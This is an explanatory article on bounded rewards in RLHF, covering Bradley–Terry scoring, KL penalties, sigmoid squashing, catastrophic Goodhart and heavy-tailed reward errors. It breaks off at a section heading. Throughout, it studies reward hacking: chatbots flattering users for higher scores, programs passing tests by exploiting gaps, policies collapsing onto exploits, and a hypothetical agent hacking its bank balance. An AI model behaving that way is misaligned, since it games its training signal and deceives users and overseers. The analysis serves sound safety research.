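# Bounded rewards and the limits they place on optimization pressure

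## What a bounded reward is and what optimization pressure means

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to get higher rewards later. A bounded reward always lies between two fixed numbers, such as 0 and 1. The upper limit matters in AI safety because rewards contain errors. Some behaviors that nobody wants score well, and a system that is trained hard tends to find them. Capping the reward seems like an easy precaution, and a chatbot example will help define the terms needed to judge whether it works.

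### A chatbot and its learned score

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives helpful answers. Nobody can write helpfulness down as a formula, so the company asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), involves two different rewards. The true reward is how helpful the answers really are, which is what the company cares about. The proxy reward is the score that training raises. Here it comes from the reward model, but in other cases it may come from another model acting as a judge, or from a test.

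In practice, a higher reward doesn't always mean the intended goal is better met. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats even a nearly perfect reward model as at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users. Long, confident answers can score well without helping anyone more, and a quirk in the reward model can raise the scores of answers that repeat rare words. In a notorious example of flattery after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares the general problem to an exam, where marks track knowledge reasonably well until students have a strong enough reason to cheat.

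Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Answer A is vague. Answer B gives the right steps. Answer C gives the same steps, but also falsely promises that they never fail and compliments the user's taste in wine. The reward model scores the answers 0, 2 and 6.

These scores get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

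P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. In the first fraction, each answer has a positive strength, the exponential of its score, and B's probability of winning is its share of the total strength. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(B)) leaves only the difference between the scores. The sigmoid of a score difference is therefore, by construction, a predicted probability of preference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, B's lead of 2 over A gives B 88%, and C's lead of 6 over A gives C 99.8%.

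Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from the choices people made. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure computes the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer's reward is well above the rejected answer's and large when it is below. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as shifting the predicted win probabilities until they match the rates at which people chose each answer.

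Adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions, so a score means nothing on its own. The scores also have no natural limit. A 99% preference requires a gap of 4.6 between two scores, a 99.9% preference requires 6.9, and each additional nine adds about 2.3.

The probabilities, by contrast, already lie between 0 and 1, so using one as the reward is an easy way to bound it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of the chatbot's answer, applies the sigmoid, and trains on the result. The chatbot's reward is then the predicted probability that a person would prefer its answer to the reference. Theorists sometimes bound the underlying score instead. For example, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) assumes a hidden reward between 0 and 1. This assumption is stronger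 than it looks, because two such scores differ by at most 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula could never predict more than a 73% preference for one answer over another, however bad the worse one was.

### How hard training pushes

Training on the score alone would let the chatbot drift anywhere that scores well. Most RLHF systems therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference policy. A policy is a rule for producing answers, treated as a probability distribution over them, and the reference policy is the chatbot as it stood before this round of training. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

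E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the answer that π gives to it, and E is the average over prompts and answers. In words: expected proxy reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. To compute the divergence, take the answers the new policy gives, compare the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy with its logarithm under the old one, and average the differences.

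Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and training moves the chatbot to B nine times in ten. This raises the expected score by 0.8, from 1.0 to 1.8, and gives a KL divergence of 0.37. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which is less than the gain, so the move is worth making. With β at 3, the penalty is 1.1 and the move is not worth making. The larger β is, the closer the chatbot stays to the reference policy. The optimal policy, known as the exponential tilt, is the reference policy reweighted in proportion to exp(reward/β).

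Optimization pressure is how strongly a policy is pushed toward high proxy reward. One can measure it by 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty on KL divergence, or by how far the policy has moved from its starting point in KL divergence. Karwowski and colleagues take the first approach, defining pressure as a quantity that grows as the restraint on the policy weakens. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take the second, setting a limit on KL divergence and looking for the best proxy reward within it.

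Distance also applies to methods with no β. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot drafts n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand drafts and 10 for sixty thousand. But KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar effect. Changes unrelated to the reward can add a lot of divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behavior.

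As optimization pressure rises from zero, the true reward at first rises with the proxy, because the answers that score higher are mostly better answers. Past some point, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. Aouad and colleagues call this regime overoptimization.

### Rescaling and squashing

There are two ways to bring large scores into a small range, and they have little in common. Rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive constant and perhaps adds another constant. Squashing passes the scores through an increasing function that flattens out, such as the sigmoid. Both keep C above B and B above A. The difference shows up once chance enters. Compare answer B for certain with a gamble that yields A or C on the toss of a coin:

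| | Raw score | Rescaled (×10, then +5) | Squashed (sigmoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 5 | 0.500 |
| Answer B | 2 | 25 | 0.881 |
| Answer C | 6 | 65 | 0.998 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 3 | 35 | 0.749 |
| Ranked higher | the coin toss | the coin toss | B for certain |

On the raw scores, the step from B to C is twice the step from A to B. After squashing, the step from B to C is less than a third of the step from A to B, and the chance of C no longer makes up for the risk of A. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) draws on von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that the only changes to the scores that preserve the ranking of all gambles are multiplying them by a positive constant, adding a constant, or both.

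A chatbot policy that gives answer A half the time and answer C half the time is the same gamble as the coin toss in the table. Training compares policies by their average reward, so squashing the rewards can change which policy ranks higher, even though it never reverses the order of two answers.

Rescaling the rewards changes the optimization pressure only if β isn't rescaled by the same factor. Multiplying all rewards by 10 while leaving β alone raises the pressure exactly as much as dividing β by 10 would. An engineer whose scores run from −50 to 50 can divide them all by 100 and truthfully report that the reward never exceeds 0.5, but dividing β by 100 as well produces exactly the same chatbot as before.

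The effect of squashing also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which the comparison data don't determine. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, but the sigmoid then gives the three answers nearly identical rewards, all within 0.0001 of the ceiling. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out this problem and, like Fu and colleagues, subtract a reference score before squashing. For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting model's own answers to the same prompt.

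One might object that squashing falsifies the reward, since it shrinks a gap that the reward model took the trouble to learn. Wang and colleagues reply that the raw gaps were never measurements of value. They imagine two answers that people would prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few users would notice the difference. Yet training on raw scores with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10. Their own transformation, the logarithm of the sigmoid, multiplies them by 1.01. (It has a ceiling at 0 but no floor, so it bounds the reward from above only.)

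Skalse and colleagues give another reason to doubt the raw gaps. If people compared answers with perfect consistency, their choices would reveal at most a ranking. The size of a gap is inferred entirely from how often people disagree or make mistakes, and the inference is correct only if their inconsistency follows the pattern the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which seems a demanding condition for human raters. There is therefore no special reason to treat the raw scores as the undistorted version, though this does not make the squashed gaps right either.

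### What the bound applies to

So far the reward has been a score for one answer, but in most of reinforcement learning a system acts many times and maximizes the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns 1 at every step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Each reward is at most 1, but the return can reach 1,000 over a thousand steps, and without a time limit it has no upper bound. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, which caps the return at 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With rewards up to 1 and a γ of 0.99, the cap is 100.

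If only the reward for each step is capped, a model can still collect more reward by continuing for more steps. This doesn't matter for the chatbot, because standard RLHF treats a prompt and its answer as a complete episode with one score. It matters when a language model works through a long task with many actions, unless it receives a single reward at the end, as in the set-up Lambert describes for models that use tools.

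Utility is a third quantity. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, meaning a whole way things might turn out, and ranks gambles by the average of those numbers. One can treat the return as a utility, as Skalse and colleagues do when they discuss gambles. But a reward is a signal given during training, whereas a utility function describes what an agent prefers. In decision theory, a bounded utility function limits how much any gamble can be worth to the agent. A chatbot trained on a bounded reward won't necessarily develop such preferences, or any stable preferences over outcomes.

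Some ceilings can be reached. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at 5, so every answer with a raw score of 5 or more received exactly 5. Answer C sits at that ceiling, and so would an answer with a raw score of 50, so the reward does not push training from one toward the other. Pass/fail tests also have a ceiling that can be reached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists such binary correctness checks among the rule-based rewards in use. Flawed answers can reach the ceiling too, since a program that passes by exploiting a gap in the test earns the same full mark as one that works correctly.

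Other ceilings can only be approached. The sigmoid turns a score of 6 into 0.9975 and a score of 7 into 0.9991, but no score yields 1, so a little more reward is always available. Utilities can have either kind of ceiling. A machine whose utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 if none does reaches its ceiling with the first paperclip. If its utility is instead n/(n + 1) for n paperclips, the second paperclip raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, the third raises it to 3/4, and the millionth still adds something. Uncertainty makes the distinction less sharp, because if the first machine is only 99.9% sure its one paperclip exists, its expected utility is 0.999 and it could, in principle, still raise it.

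Fu and colleagues' first design principle is that the reward should be bounded. They argue that very large scores tend to stop reflecting the quality of the answers and to destabilize training. Under their sigmoid, the flattering answer C still outranks the honest answer B, though its lead shrinks from 4 to 0.117, and a smaller β can make a small lead count for as much as a large one did. The two views of bounded rewards differ on whether the bound limits how hard the system optimizes or only the numbers it reports.

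## The case for bounding rewards when extreme scores are the least trustworthy

A ceiling on the reward is most valuable when the highest scores are usually mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens in RLHF. They wrote the proxy reward U as the sum of the true reward V and an error X:

U = V + X

Whether the usual penalty on KL divergence keeps a policy from exploiting errors in the reward depends on how often very large errors occur among the reference policy's answers.

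An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), however small a is, and light-tailed otherwise. Errors that follow a bell curve (Gaussian) are light-tailed, and an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of it.

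### Why a KL penalty can fail

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A second policy produces such answers once in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Their errors average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15.

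A second policy can get the same gain with a lower KL divergence, only 0.0003. It produces answers with errors above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers. These errors average 1.5 million, so the gain is again about 15.

Raising the frequency of a rare event from q to p requires a KL divergence of roughly p·log(p/q). As the threshold t rises, p can fall in proportion to 1/t without any loss of reward. The logarithm grows because q is smaller at higher thresholds, but for a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero. With the exponential tail e^(−t), the same two policies would each have a KL divergence of about 10. With a Gaussian tail, the divergence would rise from about 5,000 to about 5 million.

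Kwa and colleagues proved in general that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. This holds for language models because the score depends only on the finished text, so a policy can make whole answers more or less likely according to their scores.

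If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can barely change the average true reward. As the divergence goes to zero, that average therefore returns to its value under the reference policy, however high the proxy reward is. Kwa and colleagues named this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result, adds that such a policy matches the reference policy nearly all the time, so someone who only watches its answers could struggle to tell the two apart.

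Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward lead to the opposite result. The optimal policy reweights each answer by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of V. The true reward therefore rises just as it would if the reward contained no error, and if it has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β shrinks. This argument fails for heavy-tailed errors because the average of exp(X/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists.

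Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure on purpose. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a proxy reward made up of a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that overused "the". Later, its output was almost entirely "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

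### The tails of real reward models

Whether this threatens ordinary RLHF depends on how heavy-tailed the errors of actual reward models are. Nobody can observe those errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores, reasoning that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models of the time, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked Gaussian. Starling's were harder to interpret, with a tail heavier than a Gaussian's and one outlier. But on 16,000 texts that the chatbot Llama 7B-chat wrote, which are closer to the text a reward model scores in RLHF, Starling's scores also looked roughly Gaussian.

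Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring string it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, yet the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They concluded that these reward models were consistent with light-tailed error.

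This is only partly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Whether or Where?* that no finite sample can rule the problem out. A flaw confined to the top one-millionth of scores has almost no effect on a sample of a few thousand, but it can determine the result once the optimizer searches millions of answers.

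Hard optimization can also expose a heavy tail that ordinary sampling misses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens, under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a Gaussian's. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

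Another experiment raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the order of all answers but stretches the extreme scores, the opposite of squashing. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward, and under a KL penalty its score rose and then collapsed.

Rewards that come from the outside world may be even worse. The forum post notes that learning systems have exploited faulty physics simulations to reach values thousands of times above normal. It also describes a hypothetical agent trained to maximize its expected wealth, whose best policy includes a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to show an absurdly large balance.

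### When light tails are not enough

The theory's reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of the true reward, but Kwa and colleagues doubted that this holds in practice. Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization in their experiments, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Since the open reward models looked light-tailed, dependence seemed the more likely cause.

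They gave their own counterexample, in which the true reward follows a bell curve, answers within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores, and all other answers are scored exactly right. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers whose scores were raised by noise. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the answers above it falls to that of a typical answer, even though every error is light-tailed.

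*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traced the problem to the tail of the error. It distinguished a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then dropped the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. If the two are jointly Gaussian and the true reward varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy keeps raising the true reward even when they are correlated. The paper also constructed a case in which large heavy-tailed errors tend to accompany low true rewards. Optimizing the proxy in that case drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone is not a reliable measure of danger.

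Gui and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling when the true reward has a maximum, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. With independent Gaussian errors, the true reward approaches its maximum as the number of drafts grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the true reward levels off below the maximum, and with heavier tails it eventually falls back to that of a random draft. But if bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random even with Gaussian errors. In one simulated failure of this kind, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so a standard check of the reward model might not have revealed the problem.

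They found that such failures were rare in real collections of answers and occurred only in code generation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) adds that heavy-tailed scores may do no harm if the correct answers have the dominant tail. Catastrophic Goodhart, the most-cited failure in this debate, is therefore one of several possible outcomes. If errors are independent and Gaussian, the highest scores are the *most* trustworthy, and bounding them discards useful information.

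### How small the bound must be

Kwa and colleagues concluded that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and the forum post suggests keeping the reward between −1 and 1. An inequality in Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows why this works. If every reward lies between −M and M, then

gain in average reward ≤ M · √(2 · KL)

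With M at 1, the policy that gained 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003 could gain at most 0.024. A policy can no longer gain a large reward while barely changing, but the inequality doesn't prevent it from moving further and gaining reward from scoring errors there.

Taken literally, though, the condition is nearly always met. A chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can give only finitely many answers, so one of them has the highest score. In the experiment with "the", answers could run to at most 256 tokens, so the proxy reward was bounded, but the bound was above a billion. If M is a billion, Mroueh's inequality would allow a gain of up to 24 million at the same KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this and counted a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

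A useful bound has to be low relative to the ordinary variation in scores. If decent answers differ by a few points and the ceiling is 10 points above the average, an exploit used once in 100,000 answers can add at most 0.0001 points to the average reward. With a ceiling a billion points above the average, the same exploit could add 10,000.

A tight bound can come from squashing the rewards or from the design of the reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings, so its scores can't leave the scale. The spread of scores near the top matters even when they are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) works with rewards between 0 and 1 and measures the tail by how quickly answers become rarer as rewards approach 1.

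The bound must also apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the *average* reward instead, by maximizing σ(E[U]) − β · KL, makes things worse when errors are heavy-tailed. The first term can never exceed 1, and a policy with rare, enormous errors can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 with almost no KL divergence. Any policy that comes near the best possible total must therefore have a KL divergence near zero, which means its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. A policy that had really improved would score lower because of its larger KL penalty. Without the sigmoid, the proxy reward could always go higher, so optimization might still move the policy far enough to improve the true reward as well.

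If ordinary answers score 0 and one answer in 100,000 is an exploit that scores 1.5 million, the average score is 15. The sigmoid of that average is 0.9999997, almost the maximum of 1. Applying the sigmoid to each answer's score before averaging gives 0.500005, compared with 0.5 for a policy without the exploit.

Squashing has no effect on best-of-n sampling. As Gui and colleagues note, the method uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves its choice unchanged. Clipping at a fixed value does have an effect, because all the answers above the cap become tied and best-of-n has to choose among them in some other way.

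Bounding can also introduce error. A trading agent with clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, although extreme outcomes in finance are real. Kwa and colleagues accept this error when the reward was never the true goal. For example, researchers who trained agents on Atari games routinely clipped changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

### Rewarding the chance that an answer is good

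The argument from heavy tails supports having a bound, but does not pick out a particular one. Wang and colleagues reached theirs, in the same year, by asking what RLHF is supposed to produce. Their answer was a chatbot that behaves like the reference policy would if all its answers were good. In symbols, with "good" as a yes-or-no property of an answer y to a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

π(y | x, good) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(good | x, y)

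Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by the chance that it is good. The exponential tilt multiplies it by exp(u/β) instead, where u is the reward. With β at 1, the two agree if exp(u) equals the chance of being good, so the right reward is

u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y)

Wang and colleagues call an answer "good" if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this definition gives u = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), the log-sigmoid of the centered score.

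Training on this reward with β at 1 thus has the same ideal result as drawing answers from the old chatbot, asking someone to compare each with the reference answer, and keeping only those that win. With β at 1/2, each answer's chance of being good is squared, as if two people had to approve the answer independently.

The filter limits how common a rare exploit can become. If 20% of the old chatbot's answers would win their comparison, discarding the rest makes any surviving answer at most five times as common as before. An exploit that appeared once in a million answers would then appear at most five times in a million, no matter how high its raw score is. Training on raw scores with β at 1 would multiply the odds of an exploit that scores 20 points above an ordinary answer by nearly 500 million. However, the filter uses the reward model's predictions, so it can't remove an exploit that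 the model predicts people will like. If flattering answers made up 10% of the old chatbot's output and nearly always won, they could make up half of the new one's.

### Probability or its logarithm

Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward, which can't fall below 0, whereas the log-probability has no lower limit. The table shows how much reward one more point of raw score adds, for small changes, at three distances from the reference answer.

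| Score relative to the reference | Chance of winning | Value of a point: raw score | Value of a point: probability | Value of a point: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below | 1.8% | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Equal | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 above | 98.2% | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Well above the reference, the two transformations are nearly identical, and both give sharply diminishing returns. Far below it, the log-probability still gives almost full credit for improving a terrible answer, while the probability gives almost none, because the improvement hardly changes the answer's chance of winning.

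Using the probability as the reward suits someone who wants to win as many comparisons as possible and doesn't mind how badly the others go, because the average probability is the share of answers that would beat the reference. The log-probability is better for getting rid of bad answers. With β at 1, it removes any answer that has no chance of being good. At the same β, the probability can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, because it runs only from 0 to 1. Many bad answers therefore remain unless β is smaller.

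The lack of a lower bound does little to weaken the protection against heavy-tailed errors. If the reward model mistakenly gives a fine answer an extremely low score, the chatbot will learn to avoid that answer, which is a loss, but it can't raise its reward by seeking out such mistakes.

The logarithm also helps when a designer wants several qualities at once. Wang and colleagues compare two answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. The first has a 90% chance of being good on each, while the second has a 45% chance of being helpful and a 99% chance of being harmless. Adding the raw Bradley–Terry scores gives both answers the same total, because an excellent score on one quality makes up for a poor score on the other. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second about 45%. With β at 1, training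 then multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.8.

This reading requires the judgments of the two qualities to be independent given the prompt and answer, which is questionable if one flaw can spoil an answer on both. Summing plain probabilities would not express the same aim. An answer that is certainly helpful and certainly harmful would total 1, the same as an answer with an even chance of being helpful and an even chance of being harmless, although only the second answer could be both.

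## Why exponential tilting still favors the highest score under a bound

A ceiling on the reward limits how far one answer can outscore another, but training can still respond strongly to a small difference in score. The strength of the response also depends on β, the weight of the penalty on KL divergence. If β is small enough, a difference of 0.001 can determine which answer a chatbot gives. The formula for the optimal policy shows when this happens and what a ceiling does guarantee.

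### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The solution is the exponential tilt, which reweights the reference policy in proportion to exp(r(y)/β). Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove this in a few lines. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new policy's answers, so both parts of the objective fit into one sum:

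E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · Σ π(y) · log[ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Calling its sum Z and dividing by it gives one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π\* back into the sum turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The only optimal policy is therefore π\*.

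Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026), control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and language model researchers later rediscovered much of that work. Real training adjusts a network's weights step by step and only approximates this ideal formula.

### Range and β are interchangeable

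Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b cancels Z:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp[ (r(a) − r(b)) / β ]

The odds between two answers thus depend on their starting odds, the difference between their rewards, and β. Halving both β and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the bound's effect depends on the reward range divided by β.

### What happens as β approaches zero

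Suppose answer a has the highest reward and answer b has a lower one. The difference in the exponent is positive, so the odds of a against b grow without limit as β shrinks toward zero. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, assumes that only one output has the highest score and uses this ratio to show that all the probability ends up on that output.

The size of the lead affects only how small β must be for this to happen. If a scores 0.01 higher than b but starts out a million times rarer, the two are equally common when β is about 0.0007. At half that β, a is a million times more common than b.

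*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) assumes a bounded reward and shows that exponential tilting on a proxy reward eventually puts all the probability on whatever maximizes the proxy. Unlike a heavy-tailed reward, a bounded reward has an optimal policy for every β, but that policy still concentrates on the top scores as β falls.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that exponential tilting only reweights answers the reference policy could already give. This is weak protection for a language model, which usually gives almost every string of text some small probability.

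A more important qualification is that good answers and exploits can tie at the ceiling. Their rewards are then equal, so their relative odds stay what they were in the reference policy at every β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for pass/fail tests, where the reward is 1 or 0. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes the reference policy with all the failing outputs removed. If one passing program in a thousand cheats the test under the reference policy, one in a thousand still does in the limit. Under a sigmoid, an exploit with a slightly higher raw score would take over completely. In theory, a ceiling that good answers can reach is therefore safer than one they can only approach.

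A network can rarely represent the ideal policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that a small β then pushes it toward a handful of passing outputs. One of his examples has five possible outputs, three of them correct, and compares two policies. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in almost their original proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy does better on the objective. If a model collapses in this way, a pass/fail reward does nothing to stop it from collapsing onto an exploit.

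### The guarantee at a fixed β

If β stays fixed, a bound does provide a guarantee. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and B. Then exp(r(y)/β) lies between 1 and exp(B/β). Z is the average of these values under the reference policy, so it is at least 1. It follows that

π\*(y) ≤ π_ref(y) · exp(B/β)

Tilting can make an answer at most exp(B/β) times as common as it was. The same limit applies to any category of answers, such as those that flatter the user. For rewards between −B and B, Kang bounds the multiplier between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β), so no answer disappears entirely.

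The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. If B is 1, the largest possible multiplier is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and nearly 500 million when β is 0.05.

Even so, the bound can be useful. Suppose a designer wants to keep every exploit that starts at one answer in a million below 1% of the output. The multiplier must then be at most 10,000, which requires a β of at least 0.11 when rewards run from 0 to 1. That β still allows good answers to become much more common. If 10% of the original answers are good, with a reward of 0.88, and nearly all the rest earn 0.5, the good ones rise to about 79% of the output. The designer doesn't need to know what the exploits are, which is a considerable advantage over looking for them one at a time.

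The range alone gives only a worst case for how far the policy can move. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) show in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that the KL divergence of the tilt is always less than B/β. They then compared several rewards with the same range on a set of eight possible outputs. The policy moved relatively little when the high rewards went to outputs that were already common, and much further when they went to rare ones. In the designer's example above, the limit is 9.2 but the divergence is only about 1.3, because good answers were fairly common to begin with. Rare exploits with high scores come much closer to the worst case.

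### An example with raw and squashed scores

An example with three kinds of answers shows the effect of squashing. Under the reference policy, typical answers have a probability of about 0.9 and a score of 0, good answers have a probability of 0.1 and a score of 2, and exploits have a probability of 0.0001 and a score of 20. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.5, 0.88 and almost exactly 1. The table shows how common good answers and exploits become at each β, with typical answers making up the remainder.

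| β | Good answers, raw scores | Exploits, raw scores | Good answers, sigmoid | Exploits, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9% | 0.07% | 10.3% | 0.01% |
| 2.6 | 16.2% | 16.4% | 11.4% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 99.997% | 14.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 83.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.017 | 0% | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Exploits become as common as good answers when β falls to their reward advantage divided by the logarithm of how many times rarer they were at the start. With raw scores, this happens at β = 18 / log(1,000), or about 2.6, when good answers have barely doubled their weight relative to typical ones. With sigmoid scores, the advantage is only 0.119, so β must fall to about 0.017, by which point typical answers have dropped to roughly one in a billion.

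Part of the crossover's drop from 2.6 to 0.017 is only a change of units. Dividing the raw scores by 40 would lower it from 2.6 to 0.065 without improving the policy. The real benefit of the sigmoid is that good answers now dominate before exploits do. With raw scores, good answers don't overtake typical ones until β falls to 0.91, long after exploits have come to dominate. Good answers never make up more than 17% of the output. With sigmoid scores, good answers overtake typical ones at 0.17 and keep their lead until 0.017, which gives the designer a tenfold range of β to target. The KL divergence at the crossover, which doesn't depend on the reward's units, rises from 1.1 to 5.1.

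This range exists only if the exploit's lead over a good answer is less than about 3.1 times the good answer's lead over a typical one. The raw leads are 18 and 2, a ratio of 9, which squashing reduces to 0.3. But this result depends on where the designer sets the zero point. If a better reference answer lowered all three scores by 4, typical and good answers would both sit on the lower part of the sigmoid, where it curves upward. Their rewards would be 0.02 and 0.12, while the exploit would still earn almost 1. The ratio would then be 8.7, and exploits would again take over before good answers did.

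Squashing the reward with a sigmoid can therefore delay the point at which the exploit dominates and make a good policy easier to find. The policy still concentrates on the exploit in the limit, because the exploit still has the highest score after squashing.

### Rare answers that a judge overrates

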